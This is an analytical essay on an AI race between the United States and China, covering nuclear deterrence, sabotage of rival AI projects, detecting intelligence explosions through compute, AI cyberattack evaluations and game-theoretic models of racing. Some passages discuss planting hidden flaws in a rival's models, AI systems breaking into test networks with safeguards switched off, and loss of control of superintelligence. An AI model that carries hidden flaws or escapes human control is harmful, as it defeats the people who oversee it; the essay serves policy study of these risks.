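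Economic pressure on nuclear powers has a poor record. Winter-Levy notes that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still cannot make it do much against its will. If the American economy doubled every year while China's did not grow, it would take nine or ten years to reach a similar ratio. He adds that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

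However, North Korea's independence has come with poverty and isolation, and Chinese leaders would hardly see its position as a success. Delaney counts China as disempowered if it merely stops being a great power, which nuclear weapons cannot prevent. They may still prevent a war over that loss of status, since a government is less likely to risk destruction to keep its rank than to survive. The Soviet Union, for example, gave up its empire in Eastern Europe in 1989 without fighting for it.

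Two years later the Soviet Union itself broke up. Its tens of thousands of nuclear weapons could not protect it from a loss of support at home. A foreign AI that could cause a similar collapse would not have to overcome the rival's missiles, which makes subversion the more serious worry. Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, includes tools to "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems" among the powers enthusiasts expect from AGI.

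Fearon thinks it fanciful that an AGI could make most of a country believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, as social media has done. That would weaken a country without giving its rival control of it. The leading country's own population would be exposed to the same effects, possibly more so if it had a free press.

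### Fear for the deterrent

Even if no disarming strike is possible, a state may doubt its ability to retaliate, and some of its attempts to restore confidence could make war more likely. Winter-Levy gives several examples. Missile trucks that drive faster are harder to hit but have more accidents. A government that fears its messages will be intercepted may communicate less with its forces. If it fears losing contact altogether, it may let junior commanders decide when to fire.

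The rival might also plan to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, before any warhead had landed. Submarine-launched missiles on low, fast paths can travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, according to Pimpale, which would leave very little time to check whether a warning was real. AI hacking could make checking harder by giving the rival reason to doubt its sensors.

A state could save time by giving more of the work to AI. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of being left behind may push governments to do this, despite the risk of false alarms. Rendall and colleagues think that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, with the Soviet dead hand as a precedent. They accept that a machine might sometimes decide more rationally than a frightened person. Several nuclear powers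 have given assurances that they will not hand the decision to a machine, but Rendall and colleagues are not confident that all of them would honor these assurances.

China and Russia would feel these pressures differently. Russia would be harder to disarm because it has far more warheads, but it has less AI to help it find weaknesses in its own command system. China has a smaller arsenal but could use its AI to look for such weaknesses in its own system.

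Fearon doubts that many leaders would calmly plan a first strike, even if AGI improved its chances of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. A dispute over a data centre or a ship near Taiwan could then lead a government that never wanted a preventive war to launch a preemptive nuclear attack.

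## Could rivals see a decisive lead coming and stop it?

A state that could not trust its nuclear weapons to protect it from a rival's AI would have to stop the rival's project before it succeeded. To do that, it would need to recognise the danger in time and be able to end or delay the work. MAIM depends on the same two abilities, because a government that expects to go unnoticed, or to recover quickly from sabotage, has little reason to hold back. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* judged that states probably had both abilities while frontier training required many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change.

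### What a foreign government can watch

The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 when paper filters on weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the explosion. Some senior officials did not believe it until they saw more evidence. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman doubts that a first superintelligence would leave any comparable evidence for a rival to collect.

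Governments therefore have to watch for signs that a decisive lead is on the way. Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that MAIM relies mainly on watching computing power, chips and data centres. He thinks new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much, and they are much harder to see. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent far less than its American competitors, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

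A government that watches the wrong things can raise a false alarm or miss a breakthrough. In Arnold's example of the first mistake, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In his example of the second, they overlook a powerful new architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

Rivals could easily raise false alarms. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so a large new data centre is weak evidence of a bid for superintelligence. Its size is also a poor guide, because the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site that broke the record would be less than a tenth of the size of the largest one two years later.

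Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The state being deterred must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, its rival must be able to monitor that line, and the two must be able to communicate clearly about where it is. The rival must also have the ability and the will to carry out its threat. Finally, the threatened loss must outweigh the gain, and the state being deterred must care about losses and gains.

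Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem. AI developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software vulnerabilities, so a foreign intelligence service would be trying to find out things the developers themselves don't know. A model trained to write better code will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developers didn't intend that. It may improve further after training, when somebody gives it better tools.

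### How well computing power tracks capability

Computing power used to be a fairly good guide to a model's capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99 per cent of the computing used to train a model when the European Union drafted its AI Act. More computing in pretraining usually meant a more capable model, but developers now also get large gains from later stages, including reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

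In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence from inside the company. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pretraining loss does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

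Outsiders do not normally know even a model's loss, and models with similar losses can differ greatly in capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses that scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. According to a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, the index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, so o1's advantage equalled more than a year of progress at that rate.

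A limit on loss would also fail Abecassis's first condition, since a developer could stay within the limit while relying more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this approach might be more dangerous.

On the day Kaplan's article appeared, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. About 50,000 H100 chips could do that much computing in two months, and Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million, so an analyst counting cooling units from a satellite would have little chance of spotting such a run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers cover models trained with a tenth as much computing.

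backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on tracking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that it covered only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more. He also guessed that recent improvements in method save only about two thirds of the computing needed for a given level of capability, which would still leave a project to match Anthropic's best models quite large.

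McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, but IT之家 reports that he still regards computing power as an important foundation of AI research. One reason is that researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

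If AI increased a laboratory's research labour tenfold, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast with the same computing, or ten times as fast if computing also grew tenfold. A company attempting an intelligence explosion would therefore have good reason to acquire many chips, which foreigners might notice.

Small secret projects may also benefit less from new ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements work best in large training runs. In his invented example, a method raises efficiency by 10 per cent in a small run but quadruples it in a run 100,000 times larger.

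A government can use satellite pictures and chip sales to work out which countries and companies are able to attempt an intelligence explosion, but these are much less useful for detecting when one has begun.

### Behind the laboratory door

Rivals can test a public model the day it comes out, but laboratories keep some of their best work private. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a chart from Kaplan's article that includes internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. None of these models was public on 4 December, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model from November.

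By then the August model had existed internally for at least three months, about as long as the American lead over China in public models. A Chinese analyst who looked only at public releases could therefore underestimate the real lead by about three months. Some of these internal models may have been intermediate versions that Anthropic never meant to release, but an outsider would not know that either.

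Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI. A government worried about an intelligence explosion would most need to know this, but public tests do not reveal it.

Even evaluators with extensive access to a laboratory can struggle to judge its progress. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR such access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development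 amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half once the growth in research computing is counted separately. Given this disagreement, a spy with a few stolen documents is unlikely to reach a more reliable estimate.

A sudden jump in capability is also hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend, but the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on it. A foreign analyst might have reported that an intelligence explosion was under way after seeing only Mythos Preview, or that nothing had changed after seeing only Opus 4.7.

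China could probably see an American lead coming more easily than the United States could see a Chinese one. Arnold points out that American laboratories work in an open society and have poor security. Americans learn a good deal from the many models that Chinese companies release, but Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. If China took the lead and stopped publishing, the United States might find out late.

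Chinese leaders could also misread good information. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than influential Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. He still expects China to notice in most of the cases that matter. A very fast intelligence explosion might catch China unprepared, and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead, but one lasting months or years would probably leave China time to respond.

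Spying on a rival's project is dangerous because, as Arnold observes, the same access can be used to monitor the project or to steal from it, and the victim cannot reliably tell which the spy intends. A laboratory that expected sabotage might also release false information to make itself look less advanced. As governments took the threat of sabotage more seriously, they would have less reason to believe what they learned about each other.

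### What sabotage could stop

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government could do much more than delay the project, even if it saw the danger in time. The owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work to another one. Future projects might spread their training over many sites or put their computers underground.

Abecassis adds that developers watch a model's performance closely and save copies as they train it, so they could go back to the last good copy if someone interfered. He also notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached at Natanz. AI hardware is more varied and has many operators, some of whom would probably notice an attack and switch off the power before it spread.

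Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is easy to disrupt now. It needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings that are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but spending time and money on them would make it less competitive.

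They are right that an attacker could do a lot of damage, and Wildeford and Delaney's underground data centres are mostly a possibility for later. But blocking the supply of chips would leave the existing ones running, and destroying some of a company's computers would slow its research by less than the share destroyed. In the model Tadepalli uses, destroying half of a laboratory's research computing would slow its progress by only about 27 per cent, and halving its speed would require destroying nearly 80 per cent. The model is rough, and training the next large AI system might suffer more than research in general. Still, a few successful raids could easily leave the project running at most of its former speed.

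Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 show that commercial sites are vulnerable to an ordinary military strike. The damage interrupted cloud services in the region, including some that banks relied on, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres elsewhere. A laboratory training a very large model would find it harder to move, because few other sites would have enough spare chips. The strikes took place during an existing conflict, so they are weak evidence of whether a government would start one by bombing a data centre.

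An attacker might do better by making the leading country doubt its own AI. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or simply claim that it had. American generals might then hesitate to use those models for anything important. The claim would be easy to make, but American engineers would look for the flaws and might eventually convince the generals that there were none.

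Stealing an American model could also help China. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney's article, describes such theft as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. It would leave the American project intact, so it would probably provoke less retaliation than an attack. But it would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and China might not have enough chips to keep up with the United States even with the same model.

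The threat of massive retaliation that Wildeford and Delaney describe remains the strongest reason to doubt that a state would go beyond hacking. A Chinese leader might risk war to end the American project, but would have less reason to risk it for a three-month delay.

### AI and cyberattack

AI has recently become much better at breaking into computer networks, which may make secret sabotage easier. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set up on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network.

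The institute spent five months building the new network with a security firm and did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An older OpenAI model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The head of the institute had expected the network to remain secure for much longer.

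The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally keep the models from helping with cyberattacks. Nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A leading AI company would have staff watching for intruders, and probably AI systems watching too. Even after breaking into the company's network, an attacker would still have to set its work back by months.

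The result is still worrying, because an attack that costs a few hundred dollars can be repeated many times. But both successful models are American, and Chinese models have lagged well behind in tests of hacking, so AI currently probably helps the United States sabotage a Chinese project more than it helps China sabotage an American one. The leader can also use its best models to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before a rival has anything as good. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that the leading state might be the more dangerous one.

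### The odds a threat needs

The earlier condition for deterrence makes it possible to combine the chances of seeing and stopping a project. A state holds back from a bid for superintelligence if

pL > (1 − p)G

where G is what it would gain from success, L is what it would lose if its rival stopped it, and p is the chance of being stopped. The rival has to detect the bid and then succeed in sabotaging it, so p is the product of those two chances. If detection has a 50 per cent chance and sabotage then works 40 per cent of the time, p is 20 per cent. The threat deters only if L is more than four times G.

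| Chance of detection | Chance that sabotage then works | Chance of stopping the bid | How large L must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 4 times G |
| 75% | 40% | 30% | 2.3 times G |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 1.5 times G |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 1.5 times G |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 0.23 times G |

Better detection helps a lot, but even perfect detection would not be enough here unless the leader stood to lose more from failure than it would gain from success. If success means lasting dominance over every rival, losing the project would hardly outweigh that gain. A rival would have to threaten something besides the project, or become much better at sabotage.

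Earlier detection can help as much as more reliable detection. Suppose each attempt at sabotage takes three months and has an independent 40 per cent chance of working. A rival that discovers the bid nine months before it succeeds has time for three attempts, which raise its chance of stopping the bid after detection from 40 to 78 per cent. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, p would rise from 20 to 39 per cent, and L would have to be only about 1.6 times G.

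Whether a threat deters a government depends on that government's own estimate of these chances. If American officials thought that China had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting their project, they would put p at 8 per cent, and the threat would fail unless L were at least 11.5 times G. If China actually had an excellent source inside the laboratory, it could correct the Americans' mistake only by revealing how much it knew, and they would then start looking for the source.

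False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state gains less from holding back if its rival may attack anyway. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival mistakes a harmless project for a bid, and that sabotage again works 40 per cent of the time, in which case the victim loses L. The harmless project then has a 4 per cent chance of being wrecked. Making a bid now raises the chance of being wrecked by 16 percentage points instead of 20, so L has to be five times G to deter a bid.

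A government could detect more bids by treating weaker evidence as proof. Suppose this raised its chance of detecting a real bid to 90 per cent and of a false alarm to 30 per cent. L would then have to be only about 2.7 times G, so the threat would deter better. But if one suspicious project in ten were a real bid, three quarters of the alarms would be false. Abecassis's earlier red line, at chip factories and large data centres, would avoid much of this guesswork.

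### Why governments might act too early

A government with unclear evidence would normally do best to wait for more, but it has less reason to wait if the project may soon be impossible to stop.

Suppose a government would lose 2 units by attacking a rival's project, whether or not the project was dangerous, and 10 units if the rival's bid for a decisive lead succeeded. The government expects to learn next month whether the bid is real, but if it is, it may by then be too late to stop it. An attack made in time is certain to work. If the government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the bid is real, it should wait unless the chance of being too late is above 58 per cent. If it thinks the chance of a real bid is 60 per cent, it should attack once the chance of being too late passes about 17 per cent.

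Suppose this second government believes that the point of no return will come at some unknown moment in the next two years, with every month equally likely. The chance that it comes in the first month is only about 4 per cent, so the government waits. If, after a year and a half, the evidence is still unclear and the project seems not to have reached that point, the chance that it will do so in the following month is 17 per cent. If AI progress were twice as fast, the two years would become one, and the chance would reach 17 per cent after only six months. A government willing to attack at 17 per cent would then attack a year earlier, with no stronger evidence against its rival.

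Protecting a project can create the same kind of deadline. If China knew that the United States would finish moving its best AI work into hardened sites next spring, it would have to act before then or lose the chance. A routine software update could close a way into an American network even sooner. Such deadlines support Hendrycks and Khoja's request that states avoid sudden hardening, though no government can do much about routine updates.

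The leader may also feel pressure to act early. Arnold describes how a government close to superintelligence might expect its rival to find out and attack, and so decide to attack first. This would be preemption if the government believed that an attack was imminent. Its rival could reason the same way. Since neither can clearly observe the other's laboratories, a false report that one of them was close to superintelligence could lead both to consider striking.

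## Weighing war, loss of control and a rival's victory

A government might accept the danger of an attack if it thought its rival's victory would be worse. To judge whether that is sensible, it has to compare war, loss of control and defeat in the race on a single scale.

### A rule for comparing the dangers

Racing is better than holding back only if the harm it avoids, by making the rival's victory less likely, exceeds the harm it adds through war and loss of control. Let V, W and K be the harms of a rival's victory, a war and a loss of control. Let v be the amount by which racing cuts the chance of the rival's victory, and w and k the amounts by which it raises the chances of war and loss of control. Racing pays if

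vV > wW + kK

Suppose, purely for illustration, that racing lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 25 percentage points but raises the chance of war by 5 points and the chance of loss of control by 10. If war has a harm of 80 and loss of control a harm of 100, racing adds 4 + 10 = 14 in expected harm. It therefore reduces expected harm overall only if a Chinese victory has a harm above 14 / 0.25 = 56.

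If a Chinese victory and a war each have a harm of 80, racing avoids 20 units of harm and adds 10 through loss of control. Racing therefore does more harm than it avoids if it raises the probability of war by more than 12.5 percentage points, which would add more than 10 further units.

If only one of these outcomes can happen, then of the 25 points that racing takes off the chance of a Chinese victory, 5 go to war, 10 to loss of control and 10 to an American victory or a race that nobody wins. So in three of every five cases where racing prevents a Chinese victory, it leads to war or loss of control instead. The rule also treats the last 10 points as harmless. Katzke and Futerman doubt this, because whoever controlled an American superintelligence could seize power at home. If those 10 points carried an average harm of 20, a Chinese victory would need a harm above 64 to justify racing.

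Loss of control matters more than war in this example. Halving the harm of war lowers the threshold for racing from 56 to 48, while halving the added chance of loss of control lowers it to 36. Two people could therefore agree about the danger of war but disagree about whether to race because one of them thinks AI will be easier to control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to increase the risk of losing control of AI, because if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a system fails them. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the newest systems, both to study and to help with the research. That is a good reason to reach each level of capability sooner, but it doesn't justify spending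 less time there before moving to the next.

Katzke and Futerman offer a simpler version of the comparison, in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, so it builds. The example leaves out war, which is odd because war is a major concern of the paper. If building also raised the chance of an equally bad war by more than 10 percentage points, the United States should not build.

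### What belief in a decisive lead changes

These inputs depend on one another. If a lead in AI would be decisive, a rival's victory is much worse than if the lead would only bring commercial success, but the rival also has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that the danger from loss of control grows too, because AI able to defeat a nuclear power would be disastrous if nobody controlled it, and the rapid progress needed to create it would leave little time to learn how to control it.

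Let b be the probability that a lead would be decisive. Suppose that if it would be, a Chinese victory has a harm of 80 and loss of control a harm of 100, and that otherwise neither does any harm. War has a harm of 80 in both cases. With the earlier probabilities, racing avoids 20b units of expected harm by making a Chinese victory less likely, and adds 10b by making loss of control more likely. Racing therefore reduces expected harm overall if it raises the probability of war by less than 12.5b percentage points.

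If the danger of attack rose in proportion to b, the two effects would cancel, and sceptics and believers should make the same choice. They probably don't cancel, because even a partly convinced government must either attack or not. In one version of the earlier bargaining example, the declining state attacked only if it put the chance of a large shift in power above one in three. The danger of war may therefore stay low as belief grows and then rise steeply.

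Suppose that racing raises the risk of war by 1 percentage point when both governments put b at 30 per cent, and by 10 points when they put it at 60 per cent. The limits are 3.75 and 7.5 points, so racing is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. On these numbers, the best time to race is when losing has become frightening but the rival is not yet frightened enough to attack. A government could easily overshoot, since a rival has no reason to announce its threshold for attacking.

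The risk of war might never rise steeply. Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war unlikely, and if nuclear weapons would deter China from attacking however frightened it was, greater confidence in a decisive lead would strengthen the case for racing. But people who expect the lead to defeat nuclear deterrence can't rely on that deterrence for long.

The two governments may also disagree about what winning the race would bring. American beliefs determine how bad a Chinese victory looks to Washington, but whether China attacks depends on what Beijing believes. The worst combination for the United States may be to race for ordinary commercial reasons against a China that thinks its survival is at stake, because America would then risk war for a modest gain. If China's belief were false, the war would be just as destructive, even though the domination it was meant to prevent would never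 have happened.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The comparison so far has taken the rival's choice to race or hold back as given, but game theorists let both sides choose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical countries that can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from loss of control, misuse and instability between great powers.

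Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of coming first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and it is worthwhile if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24. The table below shows the payoffs when the shared cost is 10 and when it is 40, beside the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose for their game. Each cell lists the American payoff first.

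| | Abraham and colleagues, cost 10 | Abraham and colleagues, cost 40 | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 10, 10 |
| Only the United States races | 74, 26 | 44, −4 | 2, 0 |
| Only China races | 26, 74 | −4, 44 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 50, 50 | 20, 20 | 1, 1 |

When the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by holding back. When the cost is 40, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by holding back too and only 44 by racing. If its rival races, it still does better by racing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because both countries prefer mutual restraint and need only enough confidence that the other will hold back.

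The difference lies in what a state gets by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version shows that making a mutual race worse is not enough to remove the temptation to race. They start with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Their arguments about catastrophic risk lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. The temptation disappears only when they question whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage and so cut the payoff of racing alone to 3. Even then, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival should race. They could have made a stronger case by also lowering the payoff of racing alone to account for the risk of losing control.

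*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, calculates how likely loss of control must be to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A 10 per cent chance is enough if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a state whose rival has stopped cannot lose. The post leaves out war, which would make racing alone even less attractive. In the first case, a 5 per cent chance of losing control and a 5 per cent chance of an equally bad war would together be enough.

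A reader of the post objected that winning could be as good as losing control would be bad, since the winner might shape the whole future. The threshold would then be 50 per cent. This is close to the view of Hunter Ash, to whom the post responds. Ash argues that an agreement could not hold unless the chance of doom were well above half, because a state that is cheated cannot retaliate once its rival's AI is running.

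### How much trust restraint requires

Ash's worry about cheating applies even if the race is a trust dilemma. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that inspections need not be close to perfect. But they rate holding back alone at 0, only slightly worse than a mutual race at 1. The gap could be much larger if a state that held back alone would fall under its rival's power, while a mutual race gave it some chance of escape. With −50 in place of 0, the state would need to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

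Mutual restraint also requires both governments to prefer it to dominance. If China preferred dominance, it would race whatever the United States did, and the best American reply would be to race as well, even if Americans had no wish to dominate anyone.

Trust may also be harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive by chance in any round, with both countries earning ordinary returns from AI until then. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In the simplest case, where each country chooses a pace and keeps to it, restraint holds if the ordinary returns favour it by more than

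[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

With a shared cost of 10, the second bracket is 14. Restraint then has to yield roughly 1.6 more in ordinary returns than racing alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and 14 more if the chance is 50 per cent. An agreement that suits both countries while AGI looks distant could therefore break down when AGI looks imminent.

Root is less hopeful about repeated play. In Root's first game, the American and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the option of a preemptive strike. But cooperation can become possible once risks build up, as the invented payoffs below illustrate.

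| | No accumulated danger | Any sabotage costs both sides 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only the United States sabotages | 8, 1 | 3, −4 |
| Only China sabotages | 1, 8 | −4, 3 |
| Both sabotage | 3, 3 | −2, −2 |

The added danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, as greater shared harm does in the RAND study. But sabotage is still the best response to sabotage.

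We can't conclude much about preventive war from any of these results alone. Abraham and colleagues apply the shared cost only when AGI arrives, whereas a government would start a preventive war to keep it from arriving. They also assume that the cost doesn't depend on the prize, which they list as a limitation. Doubling A to 200 raises the left side of their condition from 24 to 54, so a cost of 40 would no longer restrain anyone. But a prize that large would also frighten the rival more. If the added danger of war pushed the cost above 54, the game would be a trust dilemma again.

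### When the race has already started

A large shared danger can discourage a state from starting a race but fail to make it stop once a rival is racing. In the RAND example, if China is racing, the United States gains 24 by racing too, whether the shared harm is 10 or 40. It suffers that harm whether or not it races, so the harm does not affect its decision.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect when states choose when to deploy AGI. Each state fears that the other will deploy first if it waits, and waiting would not protect it from a catastrophe the other caused. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy AGI even though they expect it to do more harm than good. This region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because the greater danger lowers the expected value of deploying but doesn't lead either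 state to delay. Tan expects that even a serious accident would not stop the race.

One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the loser in the RAND example received 70 instead of 20, a side would gain only 9 by racing, whether or not its rival raced. Against a restrained rival, that gain would be less than a shared cost of 10, so the game would become a trust dilemma. The difficulty is getting the winner to share, which is the commitment problem again.

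The cancellation is complete only if a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Suppose one racing country creates a shared harm of 10, but two create a harm of 40 because they cut more corners and watch each other more nervously. A United States facing a racing China would then get 26 by holding back and 20 by racing, so it should hold back. Each country would hope the other gave way first, as in a game of chicken.

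The risk of war does not fully cancel out either, because an attacker would mainly target the project that seemed about to succeed. The country that owned that project could therefore lower its own risk of attack by slowing down. By contrast, a country that loses control of its AI endangers everyone at once.

### Does precaution defeat itself?

The most common objection to restraint is that it would backfire, because if the United States slowed down, China would take the lead, build the same dangerous technology with less care and then dominate everyone else. Aschenbrenner thought an agreement to avoid this would be extremely unstable, because either side could easily break out of it.

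The charge has some force. In the earlier example, racing added 10 points of loss of control, but suppose that this counted only the danger from American projects. Suppose also that China would lose control of its AI in a fifth of the cases where it built it first. Then 5 of the 25 points that racing takes from China would be loss of control, and 20 would be Chinese victories. Racing would add only 5 points of loss of control overall, and it would be worthwhile if a Chinese victory had a harm above 45, instead of 56. If China lost control in two fifths of those cases, racing would not add to loss of control at all, and the threshold would fall to about 27.

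But the charge also assumes that China would race whatever the United States did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this assumption, because an American race could convince China that it has to race too. Suppose that China wins half the time if it races alone, a fifth of the time if both race, and never if it does not race. An American official who is sure that China will race would conclude that racing cuts China's chance of victory by 30 points. But if China has a 50 per cent chance of racing when the United States holds back and a 90 per cent chance when it races, an American race lowers China's chance of victory from 25 per cent to 18 per cent, a cut of only 7 points. A pause longer than the American lead would still be risky unless China had agreed to limits that both sides could check.

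Racing can defeat its own purpose in the same way. It is meant to keep the United States safe from a rival's AI, but it may provoke an attack that destroys the country's lead. Suppose that an American race leads China to sabotage American projects, and that in 40 per cent of cases the sabotage wipes out everything the race has gained. Racing then reduces China's chance of victory by 15 percentage points instead of 25. With the other numbers unchanged, racing is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory has a harm above 93, nearly as bad as losing control of AI.

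The usual reply is that the United States could win before China had time to act. An advance that fast would also leave less time for safety research.

Which charge is stronger depends on what China wants. A government that mainly wants to survive might attack if it were about to lose, but might stop racing if it felt safe. A government that wants to dominate would exploit an American pause and would also dislike losing. Advocates of racing who think China would use any pause to take over the world should therefore not expect it to accept the United States pulling far ahead. If advocates of restraint fear that China would go to war to avoid defeat, they should explain why it would give up a chance to win.

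### Harms that could be permanent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. They fear that officials with this attitude would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he recalled the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

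Compton's position is easier to defend if tyranny eventually ends and extinction does not. But a tyranny with superintelligence might not end, as Aschenbrenner warns. Suppose the harm of Chinese domination is 80 if it lasts and 20 if it collapses within a few decades. Its expected harm reaches the threshold of 56 when it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting. If the chance is lower, racing is not worthwhile in the original example. Two people who find Chinese rule equally repugnant could disagree about racing because only one of them expects that rule to collapse.

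Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but do not pursue the possibility that extinction would be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. In that case, it might be a mistake for the United States to join even a race that was certain to happen anyway, if joining made extinction more likely.

War is harder to rank. A limited strike on data centres might do damage that a country could repair in a few years. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but humanity would probably survive and might recover. People who care mainly about the distant future may therefore consider nuclear war much less bad than a permanent loss of control, while those who care mainly about people alive today may think it worse than living under a foreign power.

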